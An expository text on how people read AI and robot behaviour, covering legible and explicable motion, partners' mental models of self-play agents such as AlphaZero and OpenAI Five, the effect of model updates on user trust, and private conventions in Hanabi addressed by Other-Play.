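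The critical order involved two cups close together. Participants took 33% less time to work out which cup the robot was reaching for when its motion was legible than when it was predictable, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups stood far apart, there was no such difference. Legible motion did not significantly shorten the time to complete the whole order, because some people who had guessed early looked back at the robot to check. When asked to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Functional motion did worst by a wide margin, but this comparison was somewhat unfair, since the researchers had picked the least legible of several paths from the functional planner.

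Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called it direct or efficient, although it took a longer route. Their ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, and that motion which made the task easier came to seem like what they had expected. They checked this with 16 other people, who only watched videos and did not have to infer a goal. These viewers picked the predictable motion as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. Similarly, a partner who says after a game that an agent's moves were "what I expected" may be reporting that the moves were helpful.

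Legibility also takes time. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot shared control of a movement, and the robot moved in a way that showed its estimate of the person's goal. Users put in 27% less effort because they could see when the estimate was right and leave the rest to the robot. But the task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

### Explicability, transparency and explanation

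An observer who knows the goal may still judge an agent's plan by a mistaken view of the task. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines explicability as how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a known goal. The expectation comes from the observer's model of the situation, the agent's abilities and the penalty attached to each action. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has an arm that sticks out and might hit a wall on the direct route, so it goes the long way round. Someone who hasn't thought about the arm sees a pointless detour, so the plan isn't explicable to them even though it is the best one available to the robot.

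Formally, the most explicable plan is the one with the smallest distance to a plan the observer expects. The distance can be a difference in cost. If the observer thinks the best route has a cost of 10 and the robot's route has a cost of 13, the distance is 3, whatever the true costs are.

Explicability is close to Dragan's predictability, since both compare behaviour with an expectation. According to *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), the difference is that work on predictability assumes the observer has the right model of the robot, while work on explicability allows the model to be wrong. Planning researchers also use "predictable" in a narrower sense, for a plan whose remaining steps the observer can foresee. If two equally short routes lead to a known goal, both are explicable, but the observer can't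 foresee which one the robot will take. A bizarre first step may leave only one way to finish, so the observer can foresee the rest of the plan even though it still makes no sense to them.

Sreedharan and colleagues combined the three notions in a single calculation by adding the hypothesis that the agent is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. This hypothesis gives every path the same small likelihood. In the invented example, "something else" has a fixed weight of 0.05. The example also gains a wild detour on which the robot has travelled 9 units by the halfway point, with 5 still to go to A and 10 to B.

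| Path | Waste if the goal is A | Waste if the goal is B | *P*(A), two goals only | *P*(A) with "something else" | *P*("something else") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Bowed | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Wild detour | 4 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With only two goals to choose from, the wild detour looks like the most legible path. Once the observer can doubt both goals, the detour's inefficiency no longer cancels out, and it mostly makes the observer think something else is going on. The slight bow still improves legibility. Dragan and Srinivasa saw this pattern in their follow-up. In the revised account, explicability is the total probability of everything except "something else", so the detour scores badly on that too.

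Sreedharan and colleagues then tried a similar detour on people. Online participants saw part of an office robot's route and guessed what it was going to fetch. The instructions named coffee and mail but mentioned that there might be other tasks, and the map also showed a plant and a bin. The robot could not turn back, and one route took it so far to the side that it could no longer reach the mail. On the older definition, this is strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was after neither. When it took a sensible route to the coffee, 28 of 31 named the goal correctly. Everyone who saw the detour had been told that there might be other tasks, so the experiment can't show how often the doubt arises unprompted. But real teammates usually have reason to think that an agent might be doing something they haven't considered.

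Whether a plan seems sensible also depends on what else the agent could have done. In another experiment, 22 people rated how surprising they found equally long deviations from the expected route on two maps. They found the deviation slightly more surprising on the map with more good alternatives (8.2 against 7.6 on a ten-point scale).

"Transparency" has no settled meaning in this literature. Chakraborti and colleagues equate transparent plans with legible plans, as does *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026). Others use the word more broadly. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) write that greater legibility increases a robot's transparency, which makes legible motion one of several ways to be transparent.

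Explanation is easier to distinguish from the rest because it is an additional message, whereas a legible robot communicates through the same movements that do the job. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a kind of explanation called model reconciliation, in which the agent tells the person where its model differs from theirs until they agree that the plan was the best available. The robot with the protruding arm could explain that the arm would hit the wall, which would make its route explicable to the person without changing it.

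### Where the definitions come under strain

A predictable agent can leave its goal unclear, as with the straight reach between two cups. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) explains that legible motion maximises the probability of the goal given the path, while predictable motion maximises the probability of the path given the goal. The two coincide when the efficient path to the true goal would be a very unlikely path to any other. A robot driving efficiently towards one end of a corridor can't be heading for the other, so it doesn't need to exaggerate its motion. In Dota 2, by contrast, many goals share a first step. A hero leaving its base might take the same road to a fight, a threatened tower or a patch of gold, and a teammate would have expected that road in each case.

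An agent can also make a bad plan perfectly legible, because the definition doesn't depend on the quality of the goal. A hero that charges alone at an enemy tower leaves little doubt about what it is attacking. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that inexplicable plans are also illegible. That seems right for a wildly inefficient route, which makes the observer doubt every goal on the list. It doesn't follow for an efficient route to a foolish goal, because the observer may well identify the goal and question only whether it is worth pursuing. This can help a human partner, who has time to stay out of a bad plan if they see it early.

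The definition of legibility is hardest to apply to an agent with no single goal. The formula needs a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. OpenAI Five's policy contains no such list, and its training reward added up many different things. According to Dotabuff, an instant buyback had several benefits at once, and there may be no fact about which of them was the goal. If so, there is no true goal whose probability the formula could average. The learned versions of legibility that Wallkotter and colleagues review, which reward a policy for being readable, also assume a fixed set of goals.

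One remedy is to ask a question that has an answer. Goyal and colleagues point out that a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know only on which side it will pass, not where it is going. In an experiment with 45 people, they compared robots that signalled their destination with robots that signalled a passing side. People walked more smoothly with the robots that signalled a side, rated them as more competent and found them less demanding. The advantage was clearest when the robot could change its choice of side during the encounter. Similarly, a Dota 2 player would find it more useful to know whether a teammate's hero will still be in the lane in half a minute than to know that the hero is trying to win. An experimenter could also check the player's answer against what the hero does. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for such questions by defining legibility for any feature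 of the agent's model, including its goal. However, someone has to decide in advance which feature matters to the partner.

### Whether people read motion this way

All of these calculations assume that observers expect efficiency and reason backwards from it. The assumption remains common. For example, *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes an observer who picks whichever goal the observed path would reach most efficiently. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) questioned the assumption in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* by studying how people signal a goal. They first had 14 people reach for one of two bottles, with or without an observer. When observed, participants had to make their target as clear as possible through motion alone.

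The formula recommends signalling by curving the reach away from the other bottle. People rarely curved their reaches this way, except in a few layouts where one bottle partly blocked the other. Instead they moved more slowly, taking an average of 750 milliseconds rather than 650, and opened the hand to its widest earlier in the movement. Many also changed their grip, for instance by taking the farther bottle from the top. The researchers worked from ordinary video and counted only deviations of roughly 15 centimetres, so they would have missed a slight curve. Even if people seldom curve their reaches, they might easily read such a curve in someone else's, and the formula is about how people read motion.

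In the second experiment, thirty people watched a simulated robot arm use these cues in every combination and guessed its target as early as they could. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched before a correct guess, with a wrong guess counting as 1, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 without any cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone, and 0.44 with all four cues together, which was the best result. The result for exaggeration alone is some evidence against the idea that a curved path generally makes a goal clearer. But Kebüde and colleagues had modelled the robot's exaggeration on one participant's movements instead of calculating it from the legibility formula. They also suspected that the flat screen and single camera angle had made the curve hard to interpret. They cite two other studies with mixed results. In one, straight motions conveyed intent better than curved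 ones. In the other, simple motions did as well as legible ones on some robots, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

Wallkotter and colleagues think the usual way of testing these formulas is part of the problem. Researchers generate one path with their own method and one with a rival method, then ask people which is clearer. A win shows little about how the method would do on paths between other points, and comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments. Wallkotter and colleagues instead made a fixed set of paths by hand, stopped each one partway and recorded how many people named the right object. They could then check how well ten legibility scores, including Dragan's, agreed with people's guesses. They found that the viewing angle affects how legible a motion is. Dragan's original formula has no term for where the observer stands, though a later variant calculates the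 probabilities from the observer's view of the scene.

The tea experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the participants stood beside a real robot and had their own work to do. Its result holds whether or not people actually weigh up costs, as long as the formula picks out paths that let them guess sooner. But it involved only 18 people and a single robot, and participants could give the arm their full attention until they had identified the cup. Goyal and colleagues tested partners with less attention available in a second hallway experiment with 45 people. Legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect the benefit.

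## The partner's mental model: why a good move can look like a mistake

The formulas for legibility treat the observer as someone with a list of goals and a sense of how efficient each path is. Real partners assume much more. A person's mental model of an agent is their working beliefs about what it wants, what it knows and what it will do next. They need this model because they usually have to act before they can check it. For example, a Dota 2 player who sees a teammate's hero walk out of the lane has a second or two to decide whether to follow.

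People start with a new partner from what they know about other people, themselves and similar machines, and adjust as they watch. This works well enough between people because most of the starting assumptions are true. An agent that learned by self-play can violate any of them. Careful reasoning then helps little, since a valid inference from a false assumption can lead to a false conclusion.

### Four wrong assumptions

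Chess gives some clear examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) compared its choices with those of four grandmasters and conjectured why they differed.

A partner can be wrong about the agent's goal. In a drawn position, a human player may complicate the game, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero trained against itself, and it picks the move that does best against strong replies, even if the resulting position is easy for a person to handle. A spectator who thinks it is trying to unsettle this particular opponent could mistake a plain, correct move for a lack of ambition.

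A partner can also misjudge the agent's abilities. People often choose a slightly weaker move because it leaves fewer chances to go wrong later. AlphaZero calculates far more than a person can, so it can defend complicated positions that a grandmaster would sensibly avoid. In faster games, a teammate who assumes human reaction times will see only the danger when OpenAI Five attacks with a badly hurt hero. A partner can just as easily expect too much. When one of OpenAI Five's heroes stood still behind a Fissure wall, someone who had just watched it win a difficult fight might well have looked for a clever reason.

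People can be wrong about how far ahead the agent looks. A human player who is winning tends to simplify the position and finish quickly, which saves energy and reduces risk. AlphaZero was not penalised for long games in training, and it sometimes chooses a slow win that looks like a missed quick one. The journal version of the chess study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes a position where Black's king is exposed and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

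Finally, people may attribute human states such as frustration, tiredness or fear to the agent, because these states explain a lot of human behaviour that would otherwise seem pointless.

Correcting one of these beliefs leaves the others in place. A Dota player may know that OpenAI Five doesn't lose its temper and still misread an instant buyback because they think the agent should be saving gold for a fight 20 minutes later.

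### What an instant buyback is evidence of

Some invented numbers show why frustration is a reasonable explanation when the player is human. Suppose that 10% of players are frustrated, and that 60% of frustrated players buy back at once when they die, compared with 5% of calm ones. Out of 1,000 players who have just died, 100 are frustrated, and 60 of those buy back. Another 45 buybacks come from the 900 calm players. So 60 of the 105 instant buybacks are by frustrated players. In the form of Bayes' rule:

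*P*(frustrated | buyback) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57

One buyback has raised the probability that the player is frustrated from 10% to 57%. It is now reasonable for a teammate to expect rash play and no second buyback when it matters.

For an agent that cannot be frustrated, the starting probability is 0 instead of 10%. The top of the fraction becomes 0 × 0.60, and the answer is 0 whatever the other numbers are. The teammate's figures of 60% and 5% may come from years of accurate observation, but they describe people. (An agent that learned by imitating human games could be different, since it might copy how frustrated people play.)

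More evidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the teammate sees the same player buy back instantly several times, and assumes that the player's mood lasts all game and that each buyback depends only on that mood. If they consider only frustration and calm, after three buybacks they will be 99.5% sure the player is frustrated. Now suppose they start with a 1% suspicion that the player simply has a fixed habit of buying back after 90% of deaths, and split the other 99% between frustrated and calm in the same proportion as before.

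| Instant buybacks seen | Frustrated, if the only alternative is calm | Frustrated, if a fixed habit is also possible | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 53% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 74% | 25% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 46% | 54% |

With the extra explanation available, the teammate eventually reaches the right one, but only after six buybacks. Each player has to wait eight minutes between buybacks, so an ordinary match might end before then.

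Once the teammate recognises the habit, they learn very little from a buyback. Suppose the agent buys back after 90% of deaths when a fight is coming and 85% when none is. A teammate who thought a fight was 50% likely should raise that estimate to only about 51% after seeing a buyback. A human player's buyback would often be a more useful warning.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in Seoul in March 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, competing to surround territory. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side. According to Google Arts & Culture, one commentator checked his screens to see whether there had been a mistake. The move was critical to AlphaGo's win, and Schut and colleagues call it an exceptionally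 strong and novel idea.

The commentators' first reaction was probably reasonable given what they knew. They had seen a great many human games, where a move that looks badly out of place is usually a mistake. They applied that expectation to a player that had other ways of arriving at an odd move.

Two games later, in game four, AlphaGo had not properly evaluated Lee's 78th move, and it made a real mistake on move 79. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, who led the team. He first wrote that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and didn't realise its error until move 87. He then clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which estimates the program's chance of winning. That estimate was about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87, and Lee went on to win the game.

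Anyone who concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo always calculated further ahead than they did would probably have wrongly trusted move 79 too. OG's players made a similar error when they assumed that OpenAI Five had a good reason for every attack. In the fifth game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won, but that didn't show whether the move was good, because a program can win a 280-move game despite a bad move. To tell a mistake from a good move that looks like one, an observer has to work out what the alternatives would have led to, and often can't do so in time.

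### Why experience can make it worse

The people startled by move 37 were strong players. The psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, which describes how experienced people decide quickly, suggests why experts might be especially prone to this sort of error. A fire commander, for example, recognises a familiar type of situation, thinks of one course of action and imagines how it would go. If nothing goes wrong in the imagined version, the commander acts on it without comparing alternatives. Researchers have described the same pattern in trauma nurses and chess players. It works well under time pressure and with partial information, but it depends on long experience and fails when a situation is unusual or the person has misidentified it.

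Klein's model is about people's own decisions, but it could plausibly extend to how they read a partner. An expert who recognises a situation also strongly expects a competent partner to act in a certain way, and notices at once when the partner does something else. A beginner recognises fewer patterns, so the same move may seem no stranger than any other. In Dota 2, for example, a player needs some experience to associate instant buybacks with frustration.

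The chess study offers some support. Players learn three "golden rules" for the opening: control the centre, develop your pieces and bring your king to safety. Schut and colleagues think people who learn such principles lean towards certain ideas before they have examined the position. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a wasted move, but the pawn that chased the bishop no longer protects Black's king so well. In one continuation, this makes it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen, which would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

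The grandmaster called the bishop move clever after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. An expert may therefore be quicker than a beginner to misread a move, but also quicker to understand it once shown the reason, which a beginner might not follow at all. The chess study had no beginners, so it couldn't test this. Siu and colleagues compared how experts and novices rated an agent in Hanabi, but those ratings don't show who read its moves correctly.

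### Does success make an agent understood?

It is tempting to think that people will come to understand an agent if it keeps winning. The argument against this has four premises:

1. Training rewards the agent for results, and gives it no reward for being readable.
2. Some of the behaviour that gets good results differs from what a person would do.
3. People interpret that behaviour with a mental model that they formed on other people.
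4. Seeing the good results does not by itself correct the model.

If all four are true, an agent can go on succeeding while its partners go on misreading it.

The best-known self-play agents were not rewarded for making their moves readable to people. *Dota 2*'s list of rewards had no entry for readability, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) note in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that nothing in AlphaZero's training objective promoted human-like play. An agent whose training partners misread moves as people do would be an exception.

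Successful behaviour differs only partly from human behaviour. McGrath and colleagues found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game. Apparently the game itself leads any strong player to some of the same ideas. Schut and colleagues looked for the ideas that humans don't share. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and measured how many independent directions its activity covered, as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. AlphaZero's games covered about 5% more directions in one late layer and 3% more in the layer that proposes moves. So most of what AlphaZero does may be familiar, which could leave observers less prepared for the rest.

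Decent evidence suggests that people start from a human model, at least for movement. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa asked people to imagine how the robot HERB would reach for a bottle, then showed them three videos and asked which one matched. When HERB moved in the ordinary way, with equal weight on all its joints, people picked the real movement 62% of the time. When it used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the reverse of how people reach, they picked the real movement only 34% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

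Grandmasters are a good test of whether success corrects a partner's mental model, because they have prepared for years with chess programs stronger than they are. Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated AlphaZero's unusual ideas, and the grandmasters found its move in 13 of 52 cases. The researchers had selected these positions to be unfamiliar, so grandmasters would find AlphaZero's moves much more often in general. But the result does show that long exposure to superhuman play had left large gaps in their understanding. One reason may be that observers can learn so little from a win about which moves earned it.

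Success therefore does not guarantee that partners understand an agent, although a successful agent may still be easy to read much of the time. When partners do misread it, the collaboration can suffer. In the tea experiment, the purely functional robot motion got the cups, but Dragan and colleagues found that it harmed coordination.

### When the agent changes

A partner's accurate model of an agent can become wrong when developers update the agent. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She may now make worse decisions with the more accurate system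 because she still trusts it about those patients.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers who judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for that object. Accepting every recommendation would earn an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, so workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. The true labels were random, so workers couldn't become good at the task itself.

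After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now made errors only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin now made errors on objects it used to get right, and they did worse than they would have without the update. This second group's results levelled off again once they had learned the new pattern.

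An update that makes Marvin more accurate could still wipe out almost all of a worker's earnings. A worker who knows the original rule perfectly accepts 80% of recommendations, all of them correct, and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that after the update all of Marvin's errors, 15% of all recommendations, fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust it. If the worker carries on as before, 65% of recommendations are accepted correctly and 15% wrongly, so average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object.

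Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were more accurate, but they preserved only 40% to 76% of the earlier versions' correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised this share. Up to a point the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but beyond that developers had to choose between higher accuracy and preserving more of the earlier correct answers.

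Users could adapt faster if they noticed the change. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether users notice it. They asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, each with either a 2017 or a 2021 model, chosen at random. The old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and the new one ranked the correct matches much higher. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

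Participants were right about whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time. When it had changed, 57% said so, but when it hadn't, about 62% said it had, so their answers were essentially useless for detecting real changes. They could see the number of results for both searches, but differences in that number didn't significantly affect their answers. They went mainly by how accurate each search had seemed. One participant thought a new model was taking ethnic features into account, although the model hadn't changed.

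The task was hard because the photograph usually changed between searches, so a difference in results could come from the photograph or the model. Partners of a game-playing agent face the same difficulty, since no two fights are alike. Participants still rated the new model as more accurate on average, without knowing which model was which. People can apparently sense that an AI system is doing better without realizing that it is a different system.

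### Practice

When the agent stays the same, watching it for longer ought to help. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, 25 people took the test with the videos, watched HERB reach for the bottle in 13 different positions, and took the test again. To make learning easier, the researchers used a single type of task, ordered the examples from simple to complex and told participants to try to learn how the robot moved.

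Accuracy for the ordinary motion rose from 62% to 77%. It was highest, at 84%, in situations that had appeared among the examples. It did not improve for bottle positions at the edges of the table that participants had not seen in training. After nearly an hour of focused study, people still got about one movement in four wrong, although the wrong answers differed from the right one by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or elbow. The first test may also have shown participants what to look for, in which case the real benefit of practice is smaller.

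Another group of 24 people studied the version that relied on the shoulder. Their accuracy rose from 34% to 48%, still well below where the other group had started. Some questions included HERB's ordinary motion as a wrong answer. On these questions, watching the robot move differently 13 times raised the share of people who picked the real movement from 29% to 43%, but 48% still picked the ordinary motion they had originally expected.

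Dragan and Srinivasa repeated the test with more examples (21 and 29), but final accuracy did not rise. With 29 it was lower, even in situations that participants had already seen. The researchers suggest that people may have stopped trying to remember particular cases and relied on a less accurate general rule, but they caution that the drop could be due to chance. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the training as partly repetition, and argues that learners also need contrast, meaning examples of what the robot would not do. This would fit the buyback example, in which seeing the same behaviour again strengthened a wrong belief until the observer had an alternative to compare it with.

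Practice can also increase confidence faster than accuracy. The people who watched the ordinary motion rated their confidence in predicting HERB at 5.8 out of 7. In a final experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they thought they could without being hit. The arm could reach 45 inches, yet before any training they stood 33 inches away on average. After watching the examples, they moved about 7 inches closer, which put them near the actual safe distance on average, but half of them stood too close. The increase in people standing too close fell just short of statistical significance, and some may have had trouble judging real distances from video. Still, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer, because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

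### Teaching

People who watch an agent can see what it does but have to guess why. Schut and colleagues tried to teach the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that distinguished its chosen line of play from inferior lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this version then chose the stronger one's moves more often in new positions. They also discarded concepts that human games could account for equally well.

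Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, studied 13 of the remaining concepts. Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles, usually four per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the score measures how well they could predict its moves.

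| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. This is a substantial improvement for players already among the best in the world, and it took only a handful of examples per concept.

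It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. They may have picked up the specific concepts, or they may have realised that these puzzles called for strange moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The student network improved much less when it was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, but there was no such comparison group for the grandmasters. The grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so their scores may understate how much they learned.

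A correct answer could likewise hide a gap. Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's pawn move in the first round but missed the quiet queen move that was part of the same plan. The player hadn't expected such a slow attack. In the final round, the same grandmaster failed a puzzle on the same concept. AlphaZero ignored being a pawn down and advanced another pawn to gain space. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could then try to keep the extra material. The old habit of counting material had prevailed, as the expectation of ordinary motion did with HERB.

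The grandmasters also had advantages that most partners lack. They could take their time over each position and check AlphaZero's calculations on the board to see that the plan worked. A teammate in a Dota 2 fight has only seconds to act, and has to coordinate with the agent as well as predict it.

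## Conventions: signals that self-play invents and outsiders cannot read

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could check them on the board, because a strong player can work out the consequences of a good chess move. Some actions in cooperative games can't be checked this way. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was playable. "Blue" would have worked just as well, because the signal relied on a convention, a shared but arbitrary rule that gives an action a meaning it does not have by itself.

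An observer who looks for efficient action, as in the legibility formulas, can't discover such a rule. Suppose that a team uses one of two codes. In code A, "red" means that the newest card is playable and "yellow" means that it isn't. Code B is the reverse. Both codes use one information token per hint and work equally well, so the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. If the card is playable, the observer expects "red" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The observer therefore learns only which cards are red from the hint, and not whether the newest card is playable.

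The observer could eventually learn the code by checking after each hint whether the newest card was playable. But this could take many games, because the same hint may mean different things in different situations. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) adds that these meanings vary unpredictably from one training run to the next, so a person who has learned one agent's code may have to start again with another.

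### The lever that pays less

Two strangers trying to pull the same one of ten identical levers can do no better than choose at random, and they match one time in ten. In Hu and colleagues' 2020 version of this game, nine levers still pay 1 point if both players pull the same one, but the tenth pays only 0.9.

A pair that trains together still scores 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs will each have settled on one of the nine better levers, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one with a different payoff, and two strangers who both notice this can choose it and earn 0.9.

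This works only if the partner reasons the same way, but a player needs little confidence that they will. Let *q* be the probability that the partner pulls the 0.9 lever, and suppose they otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. Pulling the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9*q* on average, and pulling any other lever earns (1 − *q*)/9. The 0.9 lever is the better choice whenever *q* is above about 0.11. Agents trained by ordinary self-play will normally never choose it, because two agents that train together can always do better by settling on one of the others.

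People often use labels to solve such problems. Two friends who lose each other in New York might both think of the same landmark, which game theorists call a focal point. The lever game deliberately leaves out labels, so the players can base their choices only on the payoffs.

### How two copies develop a code

A second toy game, from the 2021 paper, shows how a signal gets its meaning. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, without losing points either way. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

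At the start of self-play, both players act almost at random. Suppose Bob happens to guess "cat" slightly more often when the light is on. Alice then scores slightly higher if she turns it on for cats, so training makes her do so more often. The light is now a sign of a cat, so training makes Bob guess "cat" even more often when he sees it. The two habits reinforce each other until the pair scores 10 every time. If Bob's initial bias had gone the other way, the light would have come to mean "dog".

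Hu and colleagues (2021) trained ten pairs like this and then mixed them. Each Alice scored 10 with about half of the Bobs and lost 10 with the rest. Mixed pairs would have scored higher on average by removing the barrier, which guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, but self-play gave them no incentive to learn this.

In Hanabi, the codes are more elaborate and the losses are larger. Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a leading self-play method in 2019, average 24.0 points out of 25 when they play with copies of themselves. When Hu and colleagues (2020) paired twelve separately trained SAD agents with one another, the average was 2.5, or 3.0 without the worst agent. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to get its partner to discard its first card, and the partner took this as an instruction to play its second card.

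A variant of SAD is also trained to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown. This seems to make agents rely more on the literal meaning of hints. These agents average 17.7 in cross-play, or 21.1 without the worst agent. The researchers then had 20 members of a board game club play with an existing self-play agent they had downloaded. This agent averaged 21.0 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with the club members, and 85% of the games with club members ended because the team had lost all three lives. A good cross-play score within one training method is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent will play with humans.

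### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed a change to self-play called Other-Play. It starts from a list of the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) of swapping the five colours (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022).

Before each training game, the program randomly relabels the colours for each player. One agent's red cards may appear blue to its partner, and its "red" hint then arrives as "blue". Both still play the same game and share its score. If the agents start using "red" to mean "play your newest card", the signal soon stops working because "red" reaches the partner as a different colour in the next game, but a rule that treats all colours alike still works.

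In symbols, where self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²), Other-Play maximises

E[ *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the list, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after its labels have been changed. An agent that always pulls a particular 1-point lever now meets a partner whose choice has been shuffled among the nine, so the objective gives it 1/9. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, so pulling it scores 0.9. In the experiment, Other-Play agents duly earned 0.9 with strangers as well as in training.

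Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of SAD agents from 2.5 to 15.3, and that of the variant with the side task from 17.7 to 22.1. The board game players also did better with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75. For each of the 20 decks, one person played with the Other-Play agent and a different person played with the self-play agent. The Other-Play team scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two. Still, 45% of the Other-Play games ended with all lives lost. Each person played only one game with each agent, so the test could not show whether people would have learned to read either agent.

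Other-Play needs the list of symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* removes this requirement by learning relabellings from the game, including some that go beyond exact symmetries. However, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the learned relabellings are approximate and may be incomplete. Other-Play also assumes, like zero-shot coordination in general, that the partner has prepared in the same way.

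Private signals can survive even with a complete list of the game's symmetries. Hu and colleagues (2020) found an Other-Play agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". (Siu and colleagues report the meaning as "discard your fifth card".) Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, because the rule is the same for every colour. A person would take the hint as a statement about colour and might do nothing with the fifth card.

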